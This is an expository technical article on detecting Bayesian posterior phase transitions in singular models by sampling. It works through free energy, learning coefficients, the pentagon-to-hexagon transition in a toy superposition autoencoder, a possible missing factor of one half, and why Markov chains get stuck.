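# Detecting which phase a Bayesian posterior occupies, and when it changes phase, by posterior sampling

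## Posterior phases, free energy and sampling: the background

Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe what is known about a model's parameters. The distribution before any data arrive is the prior, and the one that takes the data into account is the posterior. In textbook models, the posterior narrows around one best parameter as data accumulate and comes to look like a Gaussian. In neural networks, mixture models and many other models with hidden structure, most of the posterior probability can instead switch from one region of parameter space to a quite different one as the sample size grows. Statisticians call this switch a phase transition, a term from statistical mechanics, which uses the same mathematics.

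The usual way to look for a phase change is to draw many parameters from the posterior and count how many fall in each region. It is hard to know whether the draws represent the posterior, because a sampler can stay in one region for a whole run while most of the probability lies elsewhere.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let $w$ stand for the $d$ parameters of a model, $p(x\mid w)$ for the probability that the model assigns to an observation $x$, and $\varphi(w)$ for the prior density. The likelihood of $n$ independent observations is the product of their probabilities. Its average negative logarithm is the empirical loss,

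$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid w),$$

so the likelihood equals $\exp(-nL_n(w))$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w), \qquad Z_n = \int \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Here $D_n$ is the dataset, and the normalising constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood. Squared error and cross-entropy, the common training losses for neural networks, both have this form up to constants. A multiplicative constant does change the posterior, however, and halving the loss has much the same effect as discarding half the data.

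The product $nL_n(w)$ plays the part of an energy. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the full dictionary, in which the posterior corresponds to a physical system's equilibrium state and the marginal likelihood to its partition function. Physics also supplies a temperature. The tempered posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$ is

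$$p_\beta(w) \propto \exp(-n\beta L_n(w))\,\varphi(w).$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the prior, and at $\beta=1$ it is the ordinary posterior. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the parameters that fit the data best.

### What makes a model singular

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and as singular otherwise. The Fisher matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move. If the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, moving the parameters along the corresponding eigenvector leaves the distribution unchanged to leading order.

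Two parameters are enough for an example. Suppose the model is $y = abx + \text{noise}$, with standard Gaussian noise and with $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, and suppose that in truth $y$ does not depend on $x$ at all. Only the product $ab$ affects the predictions, so infinitely many pairs give the same model. The Fisher matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

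and its determinant is zero everywhere. The loss in excess of the minimum is proportional to $a^2b^2$. It vanishes along both axes, so the best parameters form a cross.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this loss to show how much room a singular model leaves for good solutions. The part of the square where $a^2b^2 \le \varepsilon$ has area of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, $a^2+b^2$, the region where the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ has area $\pi\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ these areas are about 0.22 and 0.0003, a ratio of roughly 700.

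The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent in this scaling. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the prior volume of parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss behaves as

$$v(\varepsilon) \sim \text{const}\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1},$$

where the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. The bowl has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$; the cross has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. In a regular model $\lambda$ is always $d/2$, half the number of parameters, while in a singular model it can be far smaller. A small $\lambda$ means that good parameters are plentiful and that the data pin them down loosely. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the same definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which gives the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Roughly, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerated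 error, already small, is cut in half.

### Local free energy and occupancy

A phase is a region $W_\alpha$ of parameter space, usually one that surrounds a particular kind of solution. Its local free energy is minus the log of the part of $Z_n$ that comes from the region:

$$F_\alpha(n) = -\log\int_{W_\alpha}\exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

If the phases do not overlap and together fill the parameter space, their integrals add up to $Z_n$. The share of the posterior in phase $\alpha$, its occupancy, is therefore

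$$\pi_\alpha(n) = \frac{\exp(-F_\alpha(n))}{\sum_\gamma \exp(-F_\gamma(n))}.$$

This formula is exact for any $n$ and any way of dividing the space. The phase with the lowest local free energy has the highest occupancy, and each nat (the unit of natural logarithms) of difference between two phases changes their odds by a factor of about 2.7.

The approximation comes in when one asks how $F_\alpha$ depends on $n$. Let $L_\alpha$ be the lowest loss in the phase. A parameter whose loss is higher by $\varepsilon$ has its weight cut by a factor $\exp(-n\varepsilon)$, so only parameters within about $1/n$ of the best loss contribute much. Their prior volume is about $n^{-\lambda_\alpha}$, apart from constants and logarithms, by the scaling law above. The integral is then roughly $\exp(-nL_\alpha)\,n^{-\lambda_\alpha}$ times a constant, and taking minus the log gives

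$$F_\alpha(n) \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha\log n + c_\alpha.$$

Misfit raises a phase's free energy in proportion to $n$, whereas the precision with which its parameters must be set raises it only in proportion to $\log n$. This difference in growth rates makes phase transitions possible.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) folds three things into the constant $c_\alpha$: the prior's contribution and two terms from the full expansion that Watanabe proved, $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a random term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. Treating the $\log\log n$ term as constant introduces little error, since it changes by only about a quarter of a nat between $n=200$ and $n=1000$ when $m=2$. The prior can matter more. A standard Gaussian prior adds $\tfrac12\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ nats to the free energy of a solution $w^*$.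 The whole expansion holds only for large $n$, and how large $n$ must be is an empirical question, which is one reason to sample.

### When two phases change order

A transition from phase A to phase B takes place when their local free energies change order: $F_A$ is the lower below some sample size and $F_B$ the lower above it. (Other changes can reorder phases too. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, mentions transitions in mixture models as a setting of the prior varies.) Write $\Delta L = L_B - L_A$, and likewise $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta c$. The log-odds of A against B are

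$$\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = F_B - F_A \approx n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c.$$

The critical sample size $n_{cr}$ is the $n$ at which the odds are even, so it solves

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

In the typical case, B has a lower loss ($\Delta L<0$) but a higher learning coefficient ($\Delta\lambda>0$). The logarithmic term then keeps A's free energy lower until the linear term outweighs it. If B has a lower loss, learning coefficient and constant, its free energy is lower at every sample size, so there is no crossing.

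When the two losses are equal, the linear term cancels and the odds of A against B grow only as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. With $\Delta\lambda=1.5$, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by about 32. The free energies can still cross if the constants favour the phase with the higher learning coefficient. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call this a type-B transition, in which the learning coefficient falls.

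As an invented example of a transition at finite $n$, suppose $\Delta L=-0.02$, $\Delta\lambda=1.5$ and $\Delta c=0$. The critical sample size is then about 460. (The equation has another root near $n=1$, where the approximation is useless.) Phase B holds 10 per cent of the two phases' combined probability at $n\approx324$ and 90 per cent at $n\approx588$, so the transition takes more than 260 observations, and the phases coexist throughout that range. The change is gradual even at 460, where each extra observation shifts the log-odds by only 0.017 nats.

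How gradual the change is depends mostly on $\Delta\lambda$. With $\Delta c=0$, the distance from 10 to 90 per cent, as a fraction of $n_{cr}$, is roughly $4.4/[\Delta\lambda(\log n_{cr}-1)]$, which is 57 per cent in the example. If $\Delta\lambda$ were 50 and $n_{cr}$ the same, it would be under 2 per cent, and the transition would look like a jump.

The location of the crossing is also less certain than the equation suggests. Adding 2 nats to $\Delta c$ moves it from 460 to about 577. Chance variation in the data also moves it, because the posterior depends on the empirical losses, while the formula above uses their long-run averages. If the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single observation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference over 460 observations varies by about 2 nats between datasets. This shifts the crossing by some 130 observations either way, so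 an occupancy curve averaged over many datasets will be flatter than the curve for any one of them.

Near a transition, the posterior is a mixture of two separate distributions, and Lee and colleagues model it that way. Posterior averages need careful interpretation there, because the average of a parameter or of the loss can fall between the phases, at a value that hardly any draws have.

### The same transition at another temperature

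Raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$ multiplies the energy by $\beta$, so $n\beta$ takes the place of $n$:

$$F_\alpha(n,\beta) \approx n\beta L_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha\log(n\beta) + c_\alpha.$$

Two phases have equal local free energy when $n\beta\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log(n\beta) + \Delta c = 0$. The solution is the same number as before, but it is now a value of $n\beta$. In the example, an analyst with 1,000 observations would reach the transition at $\beta\approx0.46$ without changing the dataset. Watanabe follows the physics convention of dividing the free energy by $\beta$, but the occupancy formula requires the undivided version used here.

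The replacement is exact if the long-run average loss stands in for the empirical one, as in the "annealed posterior" of *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), but only approximate with real data. With a thousand observations at $\beta=0.46$, the chance difference between the two phases' energies is $\sqrt\beta$, or about 0.68, times as large as in a fresh sample of 460. A sweep over temperature and a sweep over sample size should therefore agree on roughly where the phases change order, without matching draw for draw.

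### Markov chain sampling

The integrals above have as many dimensions as the model has parameters, and evaluating them on a grid is infeasible beyond a handful of dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead estimates them using a random walk. A Markov chain is a sequence $w_0, w_1, w_2,\dots$ in which a random rule produces each point from the one before it. The rule must have the posterior as its stationary distribution, which means that if $w_t$ follows the posterior, so does $w_{t+1}$. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a small symmetric random step and accepts it with probability $\min(1, r)$, where $r$ is the posterior density at the new point divided by the density at the old one. The unknown $Z_n$ cancels in this ratio, which makes the method practical.

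Samplers for neural networks mostly use gradients as well. Put $U(w) = n\beta L_n(w) - \log\varphi(w)$. As Levine explains, a particle that drifts downhill on $U$ while random noise of the right strength pushes it about has the tempered posterior as its stationary distribution. A computer takes finite steps,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w_t) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) also estimates the gradient from a small batch of the data at each step. Finite steps and noisy gradients both disturb the stationary distribution, so SGLD is an approximate sampler even when it runs for a very long time.

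A chain can have the correct stationary distribution and still take a long time to reach it. Early draws depend on the starting point, so analysts discard them as burn-in, but later draws are still correlated with their neighbours. Mixing describes how quickly this dependence on the past fades, and when the posterior has several phases, good mixing requires movement between them. The fraction of draws in phase A is a reliable estimate of $\pi_A$ only if the chain has crossed between phases many times. A chain of 10,000 draws that crosses once provides about as much information on occupancy as one or two independent draws, however thoroughly it explores each phase. A chain that never leaves A gives an estimate of 100 per cent, although its averages within A may still be very accurate.

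### The chain, the posterior and the training run

A chain's location, the location of the posterior mass and the endpoint of a training run can all differ, so evidence about one does not automatically establish another. A chain's location depends on its starting point, step size and length. The location of the posterior mass depends only on the model, the prior and the data. The endpoint of a training run depends on the optimiser, the initial weights and the learning rate.

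A phase transition in the posterior may not appear during training. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of a small network and found a transition between solutions shaped like a pentagon and a hexagon, but did not see it in their training runs. High barriers between the two regions could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues conjecture the converse, that transitions during training have counterparts in the posterior. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis, with some support, that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions with high posterior probability. Local methods avoid the question of how training relates to the full posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for instance, treats the neighbourhood of a point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. This can describe the solution a network has reached, but it cannot determine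 how much posterior mass lies in another phase.

Several internal algorithms can fit the same training data and still behave differently on new inputs, so people who study neural networks want to know where the posterior mass is. Occupancy is a well-defined measure of which algorithm the data and the prior favour at a given sample size, and researchers can then test whether training follows it.

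## Assigning posterior samples to phases

To measure occupancy by sampling, an analyst needs a rule that assigns each draw to a phase. The rule usually uses an order parameter, a function of the parameters whose value tells the phases apart. In physics, the magnetisation of a piece of iron is an order parameter because it is near zero above a certain temperature and clearly non-zero below it. Neural networks have no standard order parameter, and single weights are poor substitutes because very different weights can give the same solution. The analyst therefore has to work out what the solutions look like before defining one. Chen and colleagues did this almost completely for the small network in which they found the pentagon-to-hexagon transition.

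### A network whose solutions are polygons

The network is an autoencoder, which means that its target output is its own input. It has six inputs but only two hidden dimensions:

$$f(x,w)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns and $b$ holds six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each data point has six coordinates, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is non-zero. Its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

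Each column of $W$ is a vector in the plane that represents one input. When input $i$ is active, output $j$ depends on the dot product of vectors $i$ and $j$, so inputs whose vectors point in similar directions interfere with each other. Negative biases suppress weak interference but also suppress weak signals.

Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the long-run loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 6-gon, the arrows form a hexagon of radius 1.32 and every bias is about $-0.62$. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon of radius 1.17 with biases of about $-0.28$, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth coordinate. This omission accounts for 1/18, or 0.056, of the pentagon's total loss of 0.069. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon with a bias of 1/12 for the sixth coordinate, so the network always outputs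 that coordinate's average value, which lowers the loss by 1/144.

| Solution | Vertices | Positive biases | Loss $L$ | Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | Prior term $\tfrac12\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5 | 0 | 0.06874 | 7 | at least 3.62417 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 1 | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.62764 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0 | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.37767 |

For these three solutions, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in which a small move raises the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions raise it. A pentagon has three fewer, 14, because its sixth arrow (two parameters) and the matching bias can also vary within limits without affecting the output.

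### Choosing the order parameter

The long-run loss does not change if all the columns rotate together, or if the columns and their biases are reordered in the same way. Up to rotation, there are 120 different hexagons and 144 different pentagons. A raw weight cannot distinguish the two phases, because its average over all rotated and reordered copies is zero in both. Comparing raw weights between chains would also be misleading, because two chains in different copies of the hexagon would appear to disagree. A usable order parameter must take the same value on every copy of a phase.

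The loss itself meets this requirement but does not separate all the phases. By the volume scaling law, draws from a phase have losses about $\lambda/n$ above the phase's lowest loss, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt\lambda/n$. At $n=600$, losses should therefore be around 0.080 for 5-gon draws, 0.076 for 5⁺-gon draws and 0.062 for 6-gon draws, each with a standard deviation of just under 0.005. The loss distinguishes hexagons from pentagons fairly well, but the losses of the two kinds of pentagon overlap heavily.

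Chen and colleagues instead used the number of vertices of the convex hull of the six arrowheads (the shape of a rubber band stretched around them) and the number of positive biases. Rotations and permutations leave both counts unchanged.

A rule of this kind works best when no solution lies close to a boundary between regions, and the vertex count meets this condition well. An arrow in the hexagon would have to shrink from 1.32 to 0.66 before it stopped being a vertex of the hull. In the pentagon, the spare arrow is at most about 0.53 long and would have to grow to at least 0.95 to become a sixth vertex.

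The sign of a bias is less reliable, because the positive bias in the 5⁺-gon is only 0.083. Near that solution the loss rises as the square of the bias's displacement, so the posterior standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{2n}$. This is 0.03 at $n=600$, where the sign is almost always right, and 0.07 at $n=100$, where about one draw in eight would have the wrong sign.

The sign count can fail with fewer inputs. In the four-input version, the best solution is a square with all its biases exactly zero, so the slightest movement makes some of them positive. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the sign count and classified draws by vertices alone. With five inputs, they counted a draw with four hull vertices as a square with a positive bias only if that bias's arrow was shorter than 0.5. These changes are reasonable, but they show that a rule that works for one network may need changing for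 a closely related one.

Some misclassification is tolerable near a transition. Suppose a rule labels 10 per cent of pentagons as hexagons and 2 per cent of hexagons as pentagons. The measured shares will be equal when the true hexagon share is 45 per cent, an error of less than 0.2 nats in the log odds. But if the true hexagon share is 0.1 per cent, the measured share will be about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from mislabelled pentagons. An occupancy curve can therefore locate a crossing accurately but be far off on the share of a rare phase. The error rate can also vary with $n$, which adds a false trend to the curve.

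### Checking that the draws are what their labels say

A draw with five hull vertices need not be close to a regular pentagon. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this risk, and that they might have missed some critical points. If many draws in a region looked nothing like its polygon, the polygon's loss and learning coefficient would be irrelevant to the region's occupancy.

They checked this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. To compare two draws, they rotated each so that one arrow lay along the horizontal axis, listed the arrows anticlockwise, and took the smallest distance over all choices of starting arrow. They then added the number of biases whose signs differed. They inspected several draws from each cluster in the plot. At $n=1{,}000$, the largest cluster contained hexagons with biases near the predicted value, and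 a smaller one contained pentagons, some with a short sixth arrow. There were also a few 5⁺-gons.

As printed, the distance's bias term does not account for permutations. Two 5⁺-gons that neglect different inputs are two units apart for that reason alone, so the plot could split them into several clusters. This does not affect regular pentagons and hexagons without positive biases.

Inspection at 500 and 700 data points confirmed that the dominant solution had changed from pentagon to hexagon between those sizes. Chen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the occupancy curves below about 400 data points, where the posterior is so spread out that many draws lie near boundaries or resemble no known solution. High-loss variants of the square, which the classification does not track separately, also begin to have appreciable probability. The free-energy formula is least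 reliable at these sizes, so any agreement between theory and experiment could be accidental.

Comparing networks' outputs is an alternative to comparing their weights. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis report reproducing the results of Chen and colleagues and then training networks of the same shape on less sparse data. They ran each trained network on all 64 inputs made of zeros and ones, joined the outputs into one long vector and clustered the vectors by distance. Rotating the weights doesn't change this vector, and neither does changing spare parameters that never affect the output. Permutations do change it, because swapping two columns also swaps two outputs. An analyst who wanted to pool equivalent solutions would therefore still have to match up the inputs first.

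Neubauer and Assis also describe a hexagon missing from the original catalogue, with radius $\sqrt2$ and all biases equal to $-1$. It is the best solution for their sparsest data, in which the active input always equals 1. With inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, its loss is 1/12 (0.083), well above the catalogued hexagon's 0.048, so it is unlikely to affect the transition that Chen and colleagues studied. Their rule would still give both hexagons the same label, so identifying which one a chain had reached would require checking the arrow lengths and biases.

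### The occupancy experiment

The main experiment tested whether a formula derived for very large $n$ could predict a transition at a few hundred data points. Chen and colleagues used a standard Gaussian prior and sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves and sets their length automatically. For each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain as burn-in and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 draws per dataset. They repeated this for ten datasets at each sample size and plotted the average share of draws in each phase with its standard error.

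The dominant phase switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between $n=600$ and $n=700$. Chen and colleagues also checked whether every chain visited the phases that the other chains visited. They saw no sign of problems up to $n=1{,}000$, but the same sampler failed at $n=4{,}000$.

The smaller networks provided two further tests. With four inputs, the square reconstructs the data perfectly and no triangle does, so the theory predicts no transition. The square did dominate at every sample size. This case is a useful control because a classifier that produced spurious transitions might have shown one here. With five inputs, the dominant phase changed from the square to the pentagon. As the theory had also predicted, a square with one positive bias never dominated, even though it has a lower loss than the ordinary square.

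### Working out the predicted transition

Take the pentagon as phase A and the hexagon as phase B. From A to B, the loss in the table falls by 0.02055, the learning coefficient rises by 1.5 and the prior term rises by 2.7535. Chen and colleagues use the change in the prior term as $\Delta c$, so the predicted critical sample size solves

$$-0.02055\,n+1.5\log n+2.7535=0,$$

which gives $n_{cr}=601$. At that point the hexagon's better fit is worth 12.35 nats. The extra precision it requires costs 9.60 nats, and the prior costs another 2.75 because the hexagon's weights are larger.

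The speed of the switch follows from the derivative of the log-odds with respect to $n$:

$$0.02055-\frac{1.5}{601}\approx0.018\text{ nats per data point}.$$

Going from 10 to 90 per cent occupancy requires the log odds to rise by $2\log 9$, or 4.39 nats, which takes about 240 data points. If only these two phases mattered, the hexagon's share would pass 10 per cent at $n\approx477$ and 90 per cent at $n\approx721$. An experiment that sampled only at $n=400$ and $n=800$ could easily make this gradual change look like a jump.

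The predicted crossing at 601 agrees encouragingly with the observed range, but there is some reason to doubt the constant. Chen and colleagues included only the prior density at each solution, and even that is a lower bound for the pentagon, whose spare bias can be any negative number. They left out other terms, including how sharply the loss curves around each solution and how much room the spare parameters have. Without any constant, the prediction would be about 445, so the part they included already moves the crossing by more than 150 data points. For the theoretical occupancy curves, they also had to use estimated learning coefficients for the squares, although the values for the pentagons and the hexagon are exact.

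### Why different datasets switch at different sizes

Chance variation in the data moves the crossing here too, and the polygons' coordinates show by how much. The difference between two solutions' total losses is a sum of $n$ random terms, so its mean grows in proportion to $n$ and its standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt n$:

$$n\,[L_n(w_6)-L_n(w_5)] \approx n\,\Delta L+s\sqrt n\,Z.$$

Here $w_5$ and $w_6$ are a specific pentagon and hexagon, $Z$ is a standard Gaussian, and $s$ is the spread of the loss difference on one data point. The coordinates of the two polygons give $s\approx0.17$, so at $n=600$ the total varies by about 4.2 nats from one dataset to another. At 0.018 nats per data point, this moves the crossing by about 230 data points in either direction, which is about the width of the whole 10-to-90 per cent range.

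Most of this variation comes from the input that the pentagon leaves out. The pentagon's loss is higher on a dataset where that input is often active with large values. However, there are six kinds of pentagon, one for each input that could be missing, and the occupancy measurement pools them. Although their long-run losses are equal, their losses differ on any actual dataset, and the kind that leaves out the least important input in that dataset will hold most of the pentagons' probability.

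Pooling reduces the variation. If the six differences were independent Gaussian variables, the logarithm of the pentagons' combined weight would vary by about 2.7 nats between datasets, equivalent to about 150 data points. It would also be about 4 nats higher on average than the long-run losses imply, because the posterior can concentrate on whichever pentagon happens to fit the dataset best. On its own, this would delay the predicted switch by more than 200 data points. Since the experiment shows no such delay, the terms missing from the constant probably make the switch earlier, and 601 is probably close to the observed range partly by luck.

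If each dataset's occupancy curve is S-shaped and rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 240 data points, and the curves' midpoints have a standard deviation of 150 data points, the average curve takes roughly 450 data points to make the same rise. Near the crossing, a mean over ten datasets would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. This leaves the crossing uncertain by about 50 data points, so the reported range of 600 to 700 is about as narrow as this design allows.

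A study of how sharp the switch is should therefore estimate the crossing separately for each dataset, ideally by adding points to an existing dataset instead of drawing a new one at every $n$. It should also run independent sets of chains on the same data. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each random seed changed both the data and the chains, so the standard errors combine real differences between posteriors with sampling error.

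### A missing factor of one half

There is a discrepancy in how the experiment defines the likelihood. The printed model is

$$p(x\mid w)\propto\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert x-f(x,w)\rVert^2\right),$$

but the loss in the table is the average of $\lVert x-f(x,w)\rVert^2$, without the half. The prediction of 601 uses this undivided loss. If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, each data point counted for half as much as the prediction assumes. Halving $\Delta L$ and leaving the other two terms alone moves the predicted crossing to about 1,320.

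If the original prediction is right, the crossing should exactly double, to about 1,200, because with long-run losses, halving the energy is the same as halving $n$. A calculation that keeps only the prior part of the constant gives a different answer because the constant also depends on the scale of the loss.

Either figure seems to conflict with a switch observed between 600 and 700, which might suggest that the sampler left out the half, though uncertainty about the constant weakens that inference. With the half included, a crossing at 650 would require $\Delta c\approx-3.0$ instead of $+2.75$. A change of nearly 6 nats is large but not absurd, because the omitted terms depend on the curvature of the loss in 14 directions for the pentagon and 17 for the hexagon.

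If anything, the draws at $n=1{,}000$ suggest the opposite. With the undivided loss, the formula puts the odds of hexagon against pentagon at about 1,700 to 1, so a run of 3,000 draws should contain about two 5-gons and has less than a one in ten chance of containing a 5⁺-gon. Yet the t-SNE plot of a single run had a visible cluster of pentagons and several 5⁺-gons, and every chain visited phases other than the hexagon. If the sampler used half the loss and the crossing was at 650, about 5 per cent of draws would be 5-gons and between 1 and 2 per cent 5⁺-gons, which fits these observations better. But a dataset unusually favourable to pentagons, or errors in classification, could produce the same results.

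Only the sampling code can show which convention was used. Anyone using 601 as a benchmark for another sampler would need to check the code first, because a correct sampler with the other convention would find the transition at about twice or half the expected sample size.

### Phases in small ReLU networks

A transition can also occur at a fixed sample size if the true distribution of the data changes. Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* summarises an October 2021 master's thesis that found such transitions by sampling the posteriors of small ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The experiments used NUTS with a standard Gaussian prior, with four runs of 20,000 draws for each true distribution.

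These networks have another symmetry that an order parameter must remove. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Carroll worked out all the symmetries of this class of network, including extra ones that appear only for particular true functions. In the experiments, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights were combined into one "effective weight" to remove the scaling. All the units were plotted on the same axes to handle permutations.

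In one experiment, Carroll used a true network and a model with two hidden units each, and gradually rotated the true units' weight vectors towards each other. Once the vectors coincide, one unit is enough to represent the function. One phase contained parameters that used both units, and the other contained parameters in which one unit had an effective weight near zero. Carroll marked out the two phases with rings and small discs in the plane of effective weights. As the true vectors approached each other, the posterior mass moved from the two-unit phase to the one-unit phase. When they coincided, the two-unit phase was nearly empty, even though it could still represent the truth exactly. The one-unit phase needs only five parameters, while the two-unit phase needs nine, so this is the same trade-off between fit and precision, except that the misfit changes instead of the sample size.

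The other experiment used three hidden units and a true function that two arrangements of weights could reproduce. Carroll defined the phases as small balls around the known solutions, in every permutation. As Carroll rescaled one of the true weights, one arrangement stopped fitting the data and the draws near it disappeared. Carroll calls this a second-order transition, whereas the two-unit experiment showed a first-order transition between two competing phases.

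Unlike the convex-hull rule, balls and rings leave a draw unassigned if it is far from every known solution, so it does not inflate some phase's count. However, the measured occupancy depends on the chosen radius, which matters most when the posterior is broad. Carroll also discarded draws with negative outgoing weights as outliers. With flatter priors, the chains became unstable and produced draws with very high loss. The evidence for the transitions is mainly visual, with no predicted crossing point to compare with the observed one, so it supports their existence better than their exact location.

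Both sets of experiments depend on a nearly complete list of solutions, and no such list exists for large networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) argues for a shift from global to local posterior sampling for a different reason: the usual convergence guarantees for stochastic-gradient samplers rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. Local sampling also makes classification easier, since the analyst only has to detect whether a chain has left the neighbourhood where it started. However, the draws no longer measure how much of the whole posterior that neighbourhood holds.

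## Why Markov chains get stuck in one phase

Three obstacles can keep a chain from crossing between phases often enough to measure occupancy. A barrier of high loss may lie between the phases, the way into a phase may be so narrow that a chain rarely enters it, or movement within a phase may be so slow that the chain takes very long to reach an exit. These obstacles can occur together, but they grow at different rates as data accumulate.

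### Barriers of high loss

Suppose every route from phase A to phase B passes through parameters whose loss is at least $h$ above the lowest loss in A. The likelihood at those parameters is lower by a factor of at least $\exp(nh)$, so a chain whose stationary distribution is the posterior hardly ever visits them.

Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors and failure of cold start*, use a standard argument to turn this into a bound. Let $S$ be the region where the chain starts and $W$ a strip that it must enter in order to leave. A chain started from the whole posterior is in $W$ with probability $\pi(W)$ at every step, and its starting point lies in $S$ with probability $\pi(S)$. If it starts from a posterior draw within $S$, its chance of being in $W$ at any given step is therefore at most $\pi(W)/\pi(S)$. Adding up $K$ steps gives

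$$\Pr(\text{the chain enters } W \text{ within } K \text{ steps}) \le K\,\frac{\pi(W)}{\pi(S)}.$$

The chain thus typically needs at least about $\pi(S)/\pi(W)$ steps to leave the phase. For a loss barrier, this ratio grows roughly like $\exp(nh)$, up to powers of $n$ that arise because the strip and the phase differ in volume.

If the barrier were 0.02 nats per data point, the factor would be about 22,000 at $n=500$, 490 million at $n=1{,}000$ and $2\times10^{17}$ at $n=2{,}000$. Doubling the data squares the waiting time, so a sampler that works well at one sample size can be useless at twice that size. Gradients do not help, because on the near side of the barrier they point back into the phase. A sampler can avoid the bound only by jumping over the strip in a single step, which is difficult in high dimensions, or by changing the distribution it samples, as replica exchange does by swapping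 states between temperatures.

### Narrow entrances

A chain can also get stuck when the loss has no barrier. Bandeira and colleagues constructed regression problems in which the posterior density rises steadily towards a single peak and nearly all the posterior probability lies close to it. Common samplers can still take time exponential in the number of observations to reach that region.

A chain can get stuck away from a peak because the region near the peak has so little volume. In $D$ dimensions, a thin shell of radius $r$ has volume proportional to $r^{D-1}$. With 100 parameters, halving the distance to the peak shrinks the shell's volume by a factor of $2^{99}$, or about 69 nats. If the log-likelihood rises by less than 69 nats between the two shells, the inner one holds less probability, even though every point in it has a higher density. Most random moves lead outwards, and their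 effect outweighs that of the weak gradient towards the peak. In the constructed problems, the log-likelihood rises slowly at first and steeply only near the peak, so the intermediate shells hold very little probability and act as the strip $W$.

The theorem covers samplers that take short steps, including a Langevin sampler with an accept-or-reject correction, and it applies only to bad starting points. Longer steps don't help much. A long step might land near the peak by luck, but nearly all later proposals of the same size would miss that region, so the chain would either leave again or stop moving.

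The exponential time depends on the number of parameters growing in proportion to the data. In a model of fixed size, the volume of a good region shrinks only as a power of $n$, so the delay from a narrow entrance should grow more slowly with $n$ than the delay from a loss barrier. But in a large network the exponent may be large. Running plain gradient descent from draws in phase A can help tell the two obstacles apart. If it reaches phase B with the loss falling all the way, that route has no loss barrier, and volume is the more likely obstacle.

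### Slow movement inside a valley

The valley around the best parameters of a singular model can be wide in one direction and very narrow in another. One example is the cross of good parameters in the model $y=abx+\text{noise}$. For $n=1{,}000$ and inputs with unit mean square, the posterior standard deviation of $b$ is about 0.03 at $a=1$, on one arm of the cross. Near the centre, both parameters can vary by about 0.2.

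A random walk with steps small enough for the arm takes about $(1/0.03)^2 \approx 1{,}000$ steps to return to the centre, where it can change arms. If the steps are suited to the centre instead, most proposals on the arms are rejected, so the walk rarely enters an arm and then stays at the same point for long stretches. In both cases, the chain may estimate each arm's probability poorly.

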